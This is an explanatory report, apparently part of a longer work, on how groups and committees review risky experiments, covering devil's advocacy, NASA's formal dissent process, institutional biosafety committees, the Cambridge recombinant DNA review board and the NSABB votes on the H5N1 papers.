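Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, asked whether a critic who is playing a role works as well as one who means it. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two other people also preferred a low amount. In the dissent conditions, another person argued for a high amount. Some participants believed that the dissenter meant it, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The arguments were the same because the experimenters had written them in advance.

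Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Sincere dissent led them to think about both sides, while the devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and rated the solutions that people came up with. They compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one known to agree with the position she had to defend, one known to disagree with it, and one who kept her own view to herself. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the advocates. Surprisingly, this included the advocate who believed her own case, so telling people that an objection was assigned is apparently enough to weaken it.

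In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending. A group may also feel it has done its duty by listening to the other side, and become more confident in its original plan.

Committee members also have a rational reason to discount an appointed advocate's opinion. If one of the seven members sincerely thinks the experiment is unsafe, her colleagues should raise their estimate of the risk from 5% to about 11% on her opinion alone. But if she is an appointed advocate who would have said the same about any proposal, they should keep their estimate at 5% unless she presents specific facts that justify changing it.

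Defenders of the method have a good reply to Nemeth, who compared role-players with sincere dissenters. A committee whose members all agree has no sincere dissenter, so the relevant comparison is with no criticism at all, and an assigned critic usually does better than that. Defenders also blame poor performance on poor technique. Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates* recommends coaching advocates to ask questions and help develop several strong options instead of just saying no. This advice is plausible, but the piece doesn't test it.

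Both sides can accept that a group should look for real disagreement first. In 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates in a hidden-profile task. Groups hardly ever found the right candidate when they started out agreeing on a wrong one. They found the right one significantly more often when members disagreed at first, even if every member's first choice was wrong.

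The chair should therefore read the members' private estimates before appointing anyone. If one member puts the risk at 25%, she should present the case against the experiment as her own view, not as a "devil's advocate". The committee needs someone to play that role only if nobody has doubts.

### Tests of the premortem

Premortems avoid some of these problems because everyone criticises the plan, so no one is singled out as the critic. But the evidence for them is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein's article cites a 1989 experiment as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. However, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, who ran the experiment, studied the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. They also found that the benefit came from treating the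 outcome as certain, and that placing it in the past made little difference.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran a more direct test in 2010. They asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways, such as by listing pros and cons. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the plan was. A premortem could lead a committee that is already too cautious to reject an experiment it should run.

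### NASA's formal dissent procedure

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had made a hole in its wing during launch. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) reports that the accident investigators wanted engineers with no responsibility for cost or schedule to control the technical requirements. NASA now has separate "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health, and funds them independently of the projects they check.

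These officials also oversee NASA's Formal Dissent process, which any individual or organisation may use, whatever their seniority. NASA (2023) gives a team member three choices about a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or dissent formally. A formal dissent then goes through these steps.

1. The objector asks for the dissent to be recorded and resolved. She needs a clear rationale, and vague opposition does not count.
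2. She and the people she disagrees with jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions, their reasons and what each side recommends.
3. They present this together to the next level of management. If the dispute is between a project and a technical authority, it goes up both chains at once.
4. The managers at that level decide. If they overrule her, they must explain why to her and to the people above them.
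5. If she is still not satisfied, she can appeal one level at a time, as far as the Administrator, who runs the agency.

NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ’s* explains an earlier version, which also required notifying the manager two levels up so that the next appeal would not come as a surprise. It gives a good reason for the joint memo: other programmes had found that writing a dispute down made it less personal and often settled it before it went higher.

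The steps do not include stopping work during an appeal. In that earlier version, the head of safety could suspend any operation in an extreme case. An ordinary engineer could require senior people to hear an objection but could not halt the work in the meantime.

An organization can have rules like these without anyone trusting them. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels in US federal agencies by the watchdog group POGO, found few public cases in which a dissent led to a change. Successes may be less visible than failures, because a manager who changes a plan after a dissent has no reason to announce it. NASA's record includes two well-documented cases.

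#### *Discovery*, 2006

In June 2006 NASA held a two-day review to decide whether *Discovery* was ready for mission STS-121. The dispute was about the ice-frost ramps, pieces of foam over 37 metal brackets on the fuel tank. Engineers had found that cracks could form under the foam, and they feared that a large piece might break off and hit the orbiter. They had rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", which, according to SpaceNews, meant NASA would probably lose an orbiter this way at some point in 100 flights.

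Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, both voted no-go. *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (Bergin, 2006) reports that a safety panel at the Marshall Space Flight Center had rejected the tank builder's account of the risk. But the other members of the review board voted to fly, and the Administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch. According to SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006), he told reporters that everything his safety and engineering offices told him was advice and that the decision was his.

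Griffin doubted the rating because the shuttle had flown 114 times without losing an orbiter to these ramps, but that record is weak evidence against it. If "probable" means an even chance of a loss over 100 flights, the risk is about 0.7% per flight, and a shuttle with that risk would have a 45% chance of completing 114 flights without one. Griffin also said he could not believe that a loss was probable over the next 16 flights. At 0.7% per flight, the chance of a loss over 16 flights is about 11%, so his view is compatible with the engineers' rating, which covered 100 flights.

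His stronger argument was that the crew would survive, because damaged foam would not stop *Discovery* from reaching the space station, where the astronauts could wait for rescue. O'Connor and Scolese accepted this. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that they wrote by hand on the launch certificate that they were no-go but did not object to the flight. O'Connor acknowledged a weakness in the rescue plan, which was that the rescue shuttle would fly with the same ramps.

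*Discovery* flew in July and landed safely, as it very probably would have done even if the engineers' rating was correct. Because of the dissent, the decision went to someone with the authority to risk the whole shuttle programme, and he had to give his reasons in public. Before the *Challenger* accident, the most senior officials never heard about the dispute. O'Connor would normally have appealed to the Administrator, Griffin, but Griffin had sat through the review and had already accepted the risk. This saved time, but it also meant that nobody took a fresh look at the decision.

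O'Connor and Scolese had been appointed to scrutinise the launch, and they also believed what they said. Their position differed from that of a devil's advocate, who is appointed to argue a case without believing it, and from that of an unhappy engineer, who believes the objections but has not been appointed to raise them.

#### Starliner, 2024

Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed on the way in, and the crew could dock only after four of them were working again. For the next eleven weeks NASA and Boeing argued about whether the astronauts should come home in the capsule. On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty.

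At the time, officials described the process as healthy. Russ DeLoach, the head of safety, told reporters that he was very focused on "combating organizational silence". According to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?*, the final decision was unanimous, and the programme's manager, Steve Stich, called the debate tense but not heated.

NASA's investigators interviewed 66 people and published a different account in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes one who recalled yelling in meetings and another who called it "probably the ugliest environment that I’ve been in". Some felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Lund noticed the same reversal too late in 1986. The management scholar Michael Roberto quotes the investigators' report at length in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026).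 Staff outside the programme believed its leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and one interviewee summed up the mood as "Why bother?" The technical authorities felt ignored, and more senior people had to step in to get the extra analysis done.

Formal Dissent was of little use for most of this time. Hyde and colleagues write that it requires an existing decision, and officials said in mid-August that there was nothing to dissent from yet. But people can give up on an argument long before anyone makes a decision. The unanimous vote at the end does not show that members had felt free to speak earlier.

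The interviewees were looking back on a bitter dispute, and some may have remembered it as worse than it was. Another thruster failed on the way down, leaving no backup for one direction of movement, but it was of a different design from the ones in dispute, so the landing did not prove the cautious side right. Still, the case suggests that the extra analysis depended on people with enough authority to insist on it.

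### AI systems as devil's advocates

A language model has no career to damage by arguing against a proposal, and several research teams have tried using one as a devil's advocate. In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues added one to groups that were making decisions with the help of an AI system's recommendations. When the language model argued against the recommendation, the groups showed signs of becoming better at judging when to follow the AI system and when to ignore it. The members' workload did not rise much.

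Soohwan Lee and colleagues (2025) focused on people who are afraid to speak. They formed 12 groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior, and had a language model add counterarguments to some of the discussions. Members were more satisfied with both the discussion and the result when the model was used, and the junior members gained most.

Satisfaction is a poor measure for a safety committee, since the most satisfied groups in the 1986 experiment made the worst plans. Everyone would also know that an AI system arguing against the experiment was playing a role, so Nemeth's findings give some reason to expect people to discount what it says. A committee could get around this by having the system produce specific, checkable objections, such as that a step in the risk assessment is unsupported, and asking a human member to check each one.

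### Appointing a dissenter

The best candidate already has doubts about the experiment and knows the subject well enough to find a fault. She should also be as independent of the people proposing the experiment as NASA's technical authorities are of the projects they check.

The critic should serve long enough to learn how the laboratory works, which someone appointed on the morning of the meeting cannot do. But a permanent critic may come to object to everything, and her colleagues will then reasonably give her objections less weight. A fixed term of a year or two is a sensible compromise, though nobody seems to have tested different lengths. She should also be free to report that she looked hard and found nothing.

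The dissenter's access to the raw data probably matters most. In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, the five-vote rule was worth only +0.02. If a dissenter with this access finds the faulty measurement half the time, and the members judge independently once she has found it, the rule's value rises to +0.24 and the share of unsafe experiments that run falls from 12.6% to 7.7%. If she sees only the summary everyone else read, she will miss the fault too, and the value stays at +0.02.

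The committee must also decide whether she can delay the experiment or only argue against it. If she can only argue, she depends on the others to act on what she has found, and they may be impatient to start. In the example, her work is worth about 0.23 per proposal, a little under a quarter of the gain from a safe run. A delay that she needs for this work is therefore worthwhile if the group loses less than that by waiting.

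If the person assigned to argue against the experiment could delay it indefinitely, she would in effect have a veto. The committee could instead let her demand one specific test, with a deadline and a written statement of what result would satisfy her. The group proposing the experiment cannot run it without carrying out the test. If the test gives that result and she still objects, she sends her objection in writing to the next level of management, and the group waits for an answer before running the experiment.

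## Biosafety committees inside research institutions

Most American universities where researchers modify genes have an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), a standing committee that can stop an experiment. The IBC reviews research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, meaning DNA or RNA that people have joined together or made. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, created the system in 1976. It requires the institutions it supports to follow its rules, the NIH Guidelines, but only encourages others to do so.

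### What the committee can decide

The Guidelines of NIH sort experiments by who must agree before they start.

| Experiment | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, if this could make a disease harder to control | the NIH Director and the IBC |
| Cloning genes for the most potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin | NIH's policy office and the IBC |
| Putting modified genetic material into human volunteers | the IBC and any other regulators |
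| Most work that modifies disease agents or whole animals | the IBC |
| Some lower-risk work, such as breeding certain modified mice | nobody, but the scientist notifies the IBC on starting |
| Exempt work | nobody |

When the IBC's approval is required, its refusal is binding. The committee decides only whether a project conforms to the Guidelines, after checking the laboratory, the procedures, the staff's training and the level of containment. Containment runs from level 1, an ordinary laboratory, to level 4, for the deadliest agents. Nothing requires the members to estimate the probability of an accident or compare it with the experiment's benefits. They deal with most risks by choosing a containment level and adding precautions, and seldom need to refuse outright.

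Biosafety committees have little power to relax the rules. They may lower containment for some experiments that put a pathogen's genes into a harmless microbe, but most other reductions need NIH's approval. If the Guidelines do not explicitly cover an experiment, the committee may not authorise it until NIH has set the containment. This is a sensible way to treat a poorly understood risk, but it depends on somebody noticing that the experiment is new.

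### Members from outside the institution

An IBC has at least five members, who together must know enough about the technology to judge its dangers. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and represent the health and environmental interests of the surrounding community. Laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4 need a biological safety officer, who sits on the committee, and some work with plants or animals requires a specialist member. NIH also recommends including a laboratory technician. Its rules on membership and procedure set no voting threshold, so institutions choose their own.

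That choice can determine whether the two outsiders' votes matter. Suppose that in the committee of seven, the blind spot affects only the five insiders, making them all approve one experiment in ten. The two outsiders always judge independently and are right 70% of the time.

| Approvals required | Unsafe experiment runs, all seven share the blind spot | Unsafe experiment runs, only insiders share it | Value, all seven | Value, insiders only |
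|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 21.3% | 21.3% | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| 5 of 7 | 12.6% | 12.6% | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 6 of 7 | 10.3% | 5.4% | −0.14 | +0.10 |
| 7 of 7 | 10.0% | 0.9% | −0.34 | +0.07 |

Under the four-vote and five-vote rules, the insiders can pass anything alone, so the outsiders can help only by persuading an insider. Under the six-vote rule, at least one outsider must agree, and that rule becomes the best of the four. The gain depends on the outsiders being good judges. If they are right only 60% of the time, the six-vote rule is worth −0.04.

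### From form to vote

Suppose a microbiologist wants to put a gene from the tuberculosis bacterium into a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. On a registration form, she lists the source of the DNA, the sequence she will insert, the host, the vector that will carry the gene into it, any protein she hopes to produce, and the containment she plans to use. The safety officer can advise her on procedures before the committee meets.

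The tuberculosis bacterium belongs to Risk Group 3, the second most dangerous of four. NIH allows a researcher to put its DNA into a harmless host at containment level 2, because the host is harmless, and lets the biosafety committee lower this to level 1. The committee checks the researcher's choice of level and whether her laboratory and staff can meet it. A member who works on the project or has a direct financial interest in it may answer questions but may not take part in the review. The committee can then approve the experiment, ask for changes or refuse, and it tells the researcher its decision. She needs its approval again before she modifies the experiment.

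Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2026) record a real case. In January the committee took up a registration called "SARS-CoV-2 Infection", in the same NIH category as the tuberculosis example. The entry lists the staff's training as complete and the containment as "BSL-2+", which usually means level 2 with some level 3 precautions. Seven of the committee's 13 members attended. If approval required only a majority of those present, four members could approve an experiment.

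### Why the votes are so often unanimous

Published minutes often show lopsided votes. Baylor College of Medicine in Houston has recorded votes of 12–0 and 13–0. At Virginia Tech, all 20 voting members agreed to require changes to a proposal. In March 2026 the committee at Main Line Health, a hospital group near Philadelphia, declined to review some protocols again until the researchers had finished revising them. These examples are not a representative sample, so they don't show how often committees agree.

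They are still very different from the votes of the committee in the running example. If 12 members judged independently and were each right 70% of the time, they would unanimously approve only 1.4% of safe experiments. For 90% of votes to be 12–0 approvals, each member would have to approve more than 99% of the time. So where unanimity is routine, either the proposals are much easier to judge than the one in the example, or the members' votes are correlated. This could happen in at least four ways.

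| Explanation | What happens before the vote | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Scientists submit routine work that any competent reader would approve | A second committee approves the same forms |
| Prior negotiation | The safety officer and the scientist fix the problems | Early drafts differ from the approved version |
| Filtering | Scientists withdraw doubtful experiments or never submit them | A log of withdrawn and abandoned proposals |
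| Conformity | Doubtful members go along with their colleagues | Private written judgements are more divided than the vote |

A 12–0 vote could result from negotiation, filtering, conformity or a mixture of them. Negotiation is the most likely explanation where the minutes show a committee sending work back, as at Main Line Health, and it is mostly good, because the scientist has made the experiment safer. Virginia Tech's vote shows that a unanimous committee can also be demanding. Filtering is harder to judge. It removes some dangerous experiments, but a scientist may also drop a valuable one to avoid the paperwork, and the minutes don't record that false no-go. Conformity is the worrying explanation, and a committee could easily test for it by comparing members' private judgements with their votes.

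### Performance and conflicts of interest

Researchers have published little about how well IBCs perform, and much of the evidence is opinion. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024) reports a survey of biosafety professionals and the people whom institutions list as IBC contacts, mainly about US rules on research that could be misused. Of 1,096 people, 541 answered at least some of the questions, which included several on how effective they thought the oversight was. Such a survey can show where staff find the rules confusing, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous experiments a committee lets through. Many of the respondents also help run the system they were asked about.

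In 2004 a watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, asked hundreds of biosafety committees for their minutes. It reported that some hardly ever met and that others would not hand the minutes over. The group was campaigning for stricter control of the research these committees oversee, but anyone can check whether minutes are missing. Missing minutes are more direct evidence of poor record-keeping than of bad decisions.

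Studies of the committees that review animal experiments look more closely at how members behave. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes interviews with 28 members at four universities in western Canada. The interviewers found a bias towards institutional or scientific interests, and concluded that heavy workloads may affect reviews. IBC members are in a similar position because they mostly judge colleagues and their employer gains from the grants.

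NIH's conflict rule covers only the most obvious cases. A member may not review her own project, but the rule doesn't prevent her from reviewing a close collaborator's, or one from someone who will vote on hers next month. It also cannot stop members from knowing whose work they are judging. Texas A&M University-San Antonio's *IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the chair declared a conflict because he or she led the project under discussion, which was outside the NIH Guidelines. The chair was right to declare it, but the other members still had to discuss their own chair's work.

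### The same protocol before different committees

One way to test a committee is to send the same proposal to several others. Researchers have done this with the boards that review studies on human volunteers, called institutional review boards in the United States and research ethics committees in Britain.

*Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* reports the best-designed test, in which researchers submitted an identical application to 12 committees in England whose members did not know that others had it. The national Health Research Authority picked committees that did not share an administrator, and the researchers standardised their replies to the committees' questions. The trial would have compared two common ways of deciding when to give premature babies a blood transfusion, and would have enrolled babies unless their parents opted out.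 Nine committees approved it and three rejected it because of the opt-out. Two committees picked at random from the 12 would have reached the same verdict 59% of the time.

American institutional review boards have differed more over procedure than over whether to approve a study. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one low-risk study of hospital improvement through 14 boards. Twelve approved it by fast-track review, two discussed it at a full meeting, and 11 of the 14 sites required documented consent. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two protocols through many boards. Both were well received, and most changes concerned consent forms, but the time to a final decision ranged from 0 to 139 days, with a median of 38.5. Some boards accepted an earlier board's decision, which saves time but adds no second opinion.

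Review boards also disagree about how dangerous a procedure is. In 2004, Seema Shah and colleagues asked 188 chairs of US review boards to classify the risk of procedures on healthy children. For an allergy skin test, 23% rated the risk as minimal, 43% as slightly above minimal, and 27% as higher than that. Doctors perform this test every day, so chairs would probably disagree more about a hazard that nobody has seen.

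In a 2001 study of animal research committees, Scott Plous and Harold Herzog had protocols from 50 US institutions reviewed a second time by another institution's committee. The two committees agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

Some disagreement is unavoidable even between good committees. Two committees of seven like the one in the running example, both using the five-vote rule, would reach the same verdict on a safe experiment only 54% of the time, because the evidence misleads some members of each. But such committees would also have many split votes. If real committees are nearly unanimous but disagree with one another, local habits or the first person to speak probably explain part of the agreement within each one. Nobody seems to have compared agreement within IBCs to agreement between them. IBCs might agree with one another more often than the English committees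 did, because NIH's categories set the containment level they start from, whereas the English committees were arguing about what counts as consent.

### NIH's changes in 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, anyone who wanted to read an institutional biosafety committee's minutes had to ask for them. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH told institutions to post on a public website the minutes of every meeting held on or after 1 June 2025. NIH also began publishing the names and roles of all committee members.

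Outsiders who request records can bring unreported infections to light. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University in College Station caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, after cleaning a chamber used to expose mice to it. The university did not report the infection to the federal authorities until the Sunshine Project asked for documents the following year. The government then suspended the university's work with dangerous agents, and the university paid a $1 million penalty. But committee members who know that strangers will read the minutes may become more guarded, as the Federal Reserve's committee did when its transcripts became public.

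In September 2025 NIH began to rewrite the rules. After six public listening sessions and more than two hundred comments, it published a draft policy in August 2026. The table combines the draft, in *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026), with the comparison issued alongside it (NIH, 2026).

| | Current Guidelines | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | recombinant or synthetic genetic material | also unmodified agents that cause human disease, toxins and prions, but no longer modified plants |
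| Approval by one member or a subgroup | not allowed | allowed for lower-risk work |
| Members who must stay out of a review | those with a part or a direct financial interest in the project | also those with any other conflict of interest |
| Incident reports | available through freedom-of-information requests | on the institution's website |
| Minutes | optional template | required template |

The wider scope would close a gap in the Guidelines, which currently require an IBC to review many experiments with modified but fairly harmless microbes but do not cover work with unmodified microbes that are much more dangerous. The US policy of July 2026 separately requires a body at the institution to review some gain-of-function work.

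Letting one person approve an experiment loses the benefit of combining judgements, so it makes sense only when the danger is small. In the running example, where one experiment in 20 is unsafe, a single approval leaves odds of 44 to 1 that the experiment is safe, which is good enough only if the possible loss is less than 44 times the gain. If one experiment in a thousand were unsafe, a single approval would be enough for losses up to about 2,300 times the gain. The draft limits single approval to work such as experiments with well-studied cell lines, and the reviewer can pass a proposal to the full committee. If the categories are right, the committee would have more time for difficult cases.

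A weakness of the wider conflict rule is that a member who has stepped aside still counts towards the quorum, the number who must be present for a valid vote. If the quorum is seven, exactly seven members attend and two step aside, five people decide, and three of them could form a majority.

The draft would also set up a national centre to collect confidential reports of near misses. NIH could not use these reports to punish an institution unless someone had been infected or the agent had escaped into the environment. The reports could eventually let committees estimate how often things go wrong, for which they now lack a record. NIH took comments until 19 October, and its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for the fall. The policy would take effect six months after publication.

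### The Cambridge review board

In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave a decision of this kind to residents who were not scientists. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments at P3, the second-highest level of containment. Biologists had agreed on precautions for such work the year before at a meeting in Asilomar, California, but Harvard's scientists disagreed about the danger. After two crowded hearings that summer, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told The Harvard Crimson that he wanted "a 100 per cent guarantee" of safety before he would vote for the research.

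The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had picked its members. Some people had suggested mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others had suggested scientists, but he thought it would be very hard to find qualified ones who had not already made up their minds, and he was wary of letting scientists with an interest in the experiments control them. So he chose residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nurse, a nun from a local hospital and a doctor specialising in infectious diseases. He named nine people in August, although newspapers reported eight members by the time of the verdict.

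The board could hire scientific consultants and ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It met twice a week for four months, and Cambridge Day describes it as working like a jury that heard arguments from both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours. An IBC that met for 90 minutes a month would take more than five years to spend 100 hours on all its business combined.

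The board unanimously recommended allowing the research at P3 under the NIH Guidelines, with extra conditions. It could only advise, but in February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to turn nearly all of its recommendations into law. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required institutions to:

- write a safety manual and train everyone in the laboratory;
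- use a weakened host microbe, at a standard called EK2, for all P3 experiments;
- test modified organisms for resistance to common antibiotics;
- try to detect whether the organisms were surviving in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses;
- put at least one community representative on their own biohazard committees.

The ordinance banned experiments that needed more protection than P3 with EK2. It also created a city committee to review proposals and inspect laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

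The EK2 rule shows how the residents reasoned. The weakened bacteria it required rarely survive outside a laboratory. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that board members expected some experiments then restricted to P4, the highest level, to be moved down to P3. Daniel Hayes, who chaired the board by then, called EK2 one more caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". The biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, thought P3 with EK2 would have been safe enough for P4 experiments. Even if he was right, an easy precaution does not have to prevent much to be worthwhile. When the possible loss is 100 times the gain, a measure that gives up a tenth of the gain is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points.

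The residents contributed by choosing among experts' proposals without having a career at stake, and by adding local inspection and penalties. They did not discover a danger that scientists had missed. Hayes said the extra conditions came from other groups' reports, and EK2 from a study at the University of Michigan. The residents also produced a decision that both sides could respect. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement", and Meselson was impressed too. Even Vellucci voted for the ordinance, though he didn't get his guarantee, a standard that no real experiment could have met.

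A jury of this kind can also be swayed by whichever side argues better. Cambridge Day says the supporters had the more polished case, although the existing data also favoured them. Residents who depend on expert witnesses also tend to overlook what the witnesses overlook. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, says the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored the possibility that someone might deliberately use the technique to cause harm.

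## Outside review of gain-of-function research

In 2011 the US government asked an outside board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whether publishing two papers on H5N1 bird flu would help someone to make a weapon. According to Church, the Cambridge debate had ignored this danger. Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had each written one of the papers, about their experiments with the virus in ferrets. The board can only advise. According to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, it has up to 25 voting members, including specialists in microbiology, public health, law enforcement and scientific publishing.

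### The two NSABB votes

In December 2011 the board recommended publishing both papers without the details needed to recreate the viruses. The experiments had shown that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, and the board wanted health officials to know this without giving everyone the method. It changed its advice at a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote in favour of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. On Fouchier's paper, the board voted 12–6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

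The board had much more information by then. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, the researchers had presented unpublished data and explained their results. They had since revised both papers. Board members also received new findings on how H5N1 was evolving in nature and a classified security briefing.

They also could no longer use the option they had chosen in December. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), the experts at the February meeting had concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the withheld details with only the scientists who needed them. US and Dutch export rules were among the obstacles.

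The members who disagreed about Fouchier's paper gave these reasons.

| | The 12 who voted to publish | The 6 who voted against |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of misuse | The mutations do not appear to make a virus that is both highly lethal and airborne | The viruses appear to be airborne and as lethal as the strain they came from |
| Value for tracking flu | The data may help officials to assess new strains and choose vaccines | Natural viruses may evolve differently, and watching for these mutations could distract from more important ones |
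| Working with other countries | Withholding the data could damage cooperation on pandemics | Cooperation is essential, but the benefits are unlikely to come soon |

The first row is a factual disagreement. The evidence was limited because only six ferrets had caught Fouchier's virus through the air. The dissenters were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains.

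Removing an option can change a vote even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. Suppose all 18 voting members preferred partial publication, and the second choice was full publication for 12 and no publication for six. They would vote unanimously for partial publication in December and, once that option was gone, 12–6 for full publication in March. The majority's reasons suggest that some members had become less worried, but the count doesn't show how many.

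### Osterholm's complaint about the meeting

One of the six dissenters was Michael Osterholm, who heads the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy at the University of Minnesota, the publisher of CIDRAP's news reports. On 12 April he wrote to Amy Patterson, an official at NIH, that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Someone leaked the letter to *Nature*. Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, reports its main points:

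- Most of the experts who spoke did this kind of flu research themselves and had an interest in the result.
- Osterholm had suggested disinterested scientists, but officials did not invite them.
- Supporters argued that the papers would help to track flu outbreaks, but nobody who did that work on the front lines was there.
- The security briefing, which he thought had influenced many members, was one of the most incomplete he had ever attended.

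NIH officials had not replied when *Nature* published the story on 16 April. Two days earlier, in the part of his statement that CIDRAP quotes, NIH director Francis Collins said only that the health secretary would make the final recommendation.

The board's own report lists a broader range of speakers, including public health officials, journal editors, security experts and people who oversaw H5N1 research in several countries. That answers part of the complaint, but a list of professions doesn't show how many speakers favoured publication. Osterholm's account should be treated with some caution because he had lost the vote, though he said he supported this kind of research. His claim about the uninvited scientists is the easiest to check, because NIH would have his suggestions in writing if he sent them.

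The complaint matters for outside review in general because even independent board members can depend on an agency with a stake in the outcome for their information. NIH had helped pay for the experiments, and its staff arranged the meeting at which the board judged the results.

All 18 members heard the same security briefing, so anything it left out would have been a blind spot for all of them. That makes their 12–6 vote weaker evidence than it would have been if they had judged independently. In that case, using the figures from the committee of seven, with each member right 70% of the time, the six extra yes votes would have multiplied the odds of safety by about 161, from 19 to 1 to about 3,100 to 1.

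The board also reviewed the work too late to make the most important decision, which was whether to make the viruses at all. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already made them, so the public had already borne the risk of an accident during the experiments. The board could reduce only the risk that others would make the same viruses, and withholding the results would have given up much of the benefit that had justified the experiments. NSABB wrote that reviewers should identify such concerns early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready. According to Osterholm's letter, Fouchier had told the meeting that he had already found another mutation that let the virus spread between ferrets, so the board would presumably soon face the same problem when he tried to publish that result.

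Both papers appeared later in 2012.

### From the 2014 pause to the 2025 order

Officials had begun to review research at an earlier stage before the March vote. A new federal policy required agencies to look for ongoing research that others could misuse. In 2014 a second policy gave research institutions a similar duty for work with 15 dangerous agents and toxins. That autumn the government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful.

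In 2016 NSABB proposed extra oversight for the small subset of gain-of-function experiments that could produce a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. The White House issued guidance for such reviews in 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, adopted its own framework, known as P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight). A group at the department weighed the risks and benefits of a proposal before NIH could fund it, but only if NIH referred the proposal.

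At NIH's infectious-disease institute, an internal committee screened proposals involving potential pandemic pathogens. If the committee thought a project needed review by the Department of Health and Human Services, the scientists could go through with the review, change or remove the risky part, or submit something else.

*High Risk Research* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counts only four projects referred to the department by July 2025. Three became acceptable after changes, and the department did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, the reviewers suggested ways to raise the benefits and lower the risks, but they found no safer method that would answer the same question.

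NIH supported about 200 to 300 projects a year with the agents and toxins covered by the rules on misuse. Most of those projects would not have met the narrower P3CO definition, so the total of four referrals does not prove that NIH missed any that did. The number could be low because dangerous proposals were rare, because scientists removed the risky parts in advance, or because the screening was poor. Outsiders cannot tell which, because NIH has not published the results of its screening.

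U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, alleges in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that NIH scientists screening a coronavirus proposal in 2016 discussed whether it needed stricter scrutiny, then relied on assumptions instead of investigating further. This was during the funding pause, before P3CO existed, but the referral worked in much the same way.

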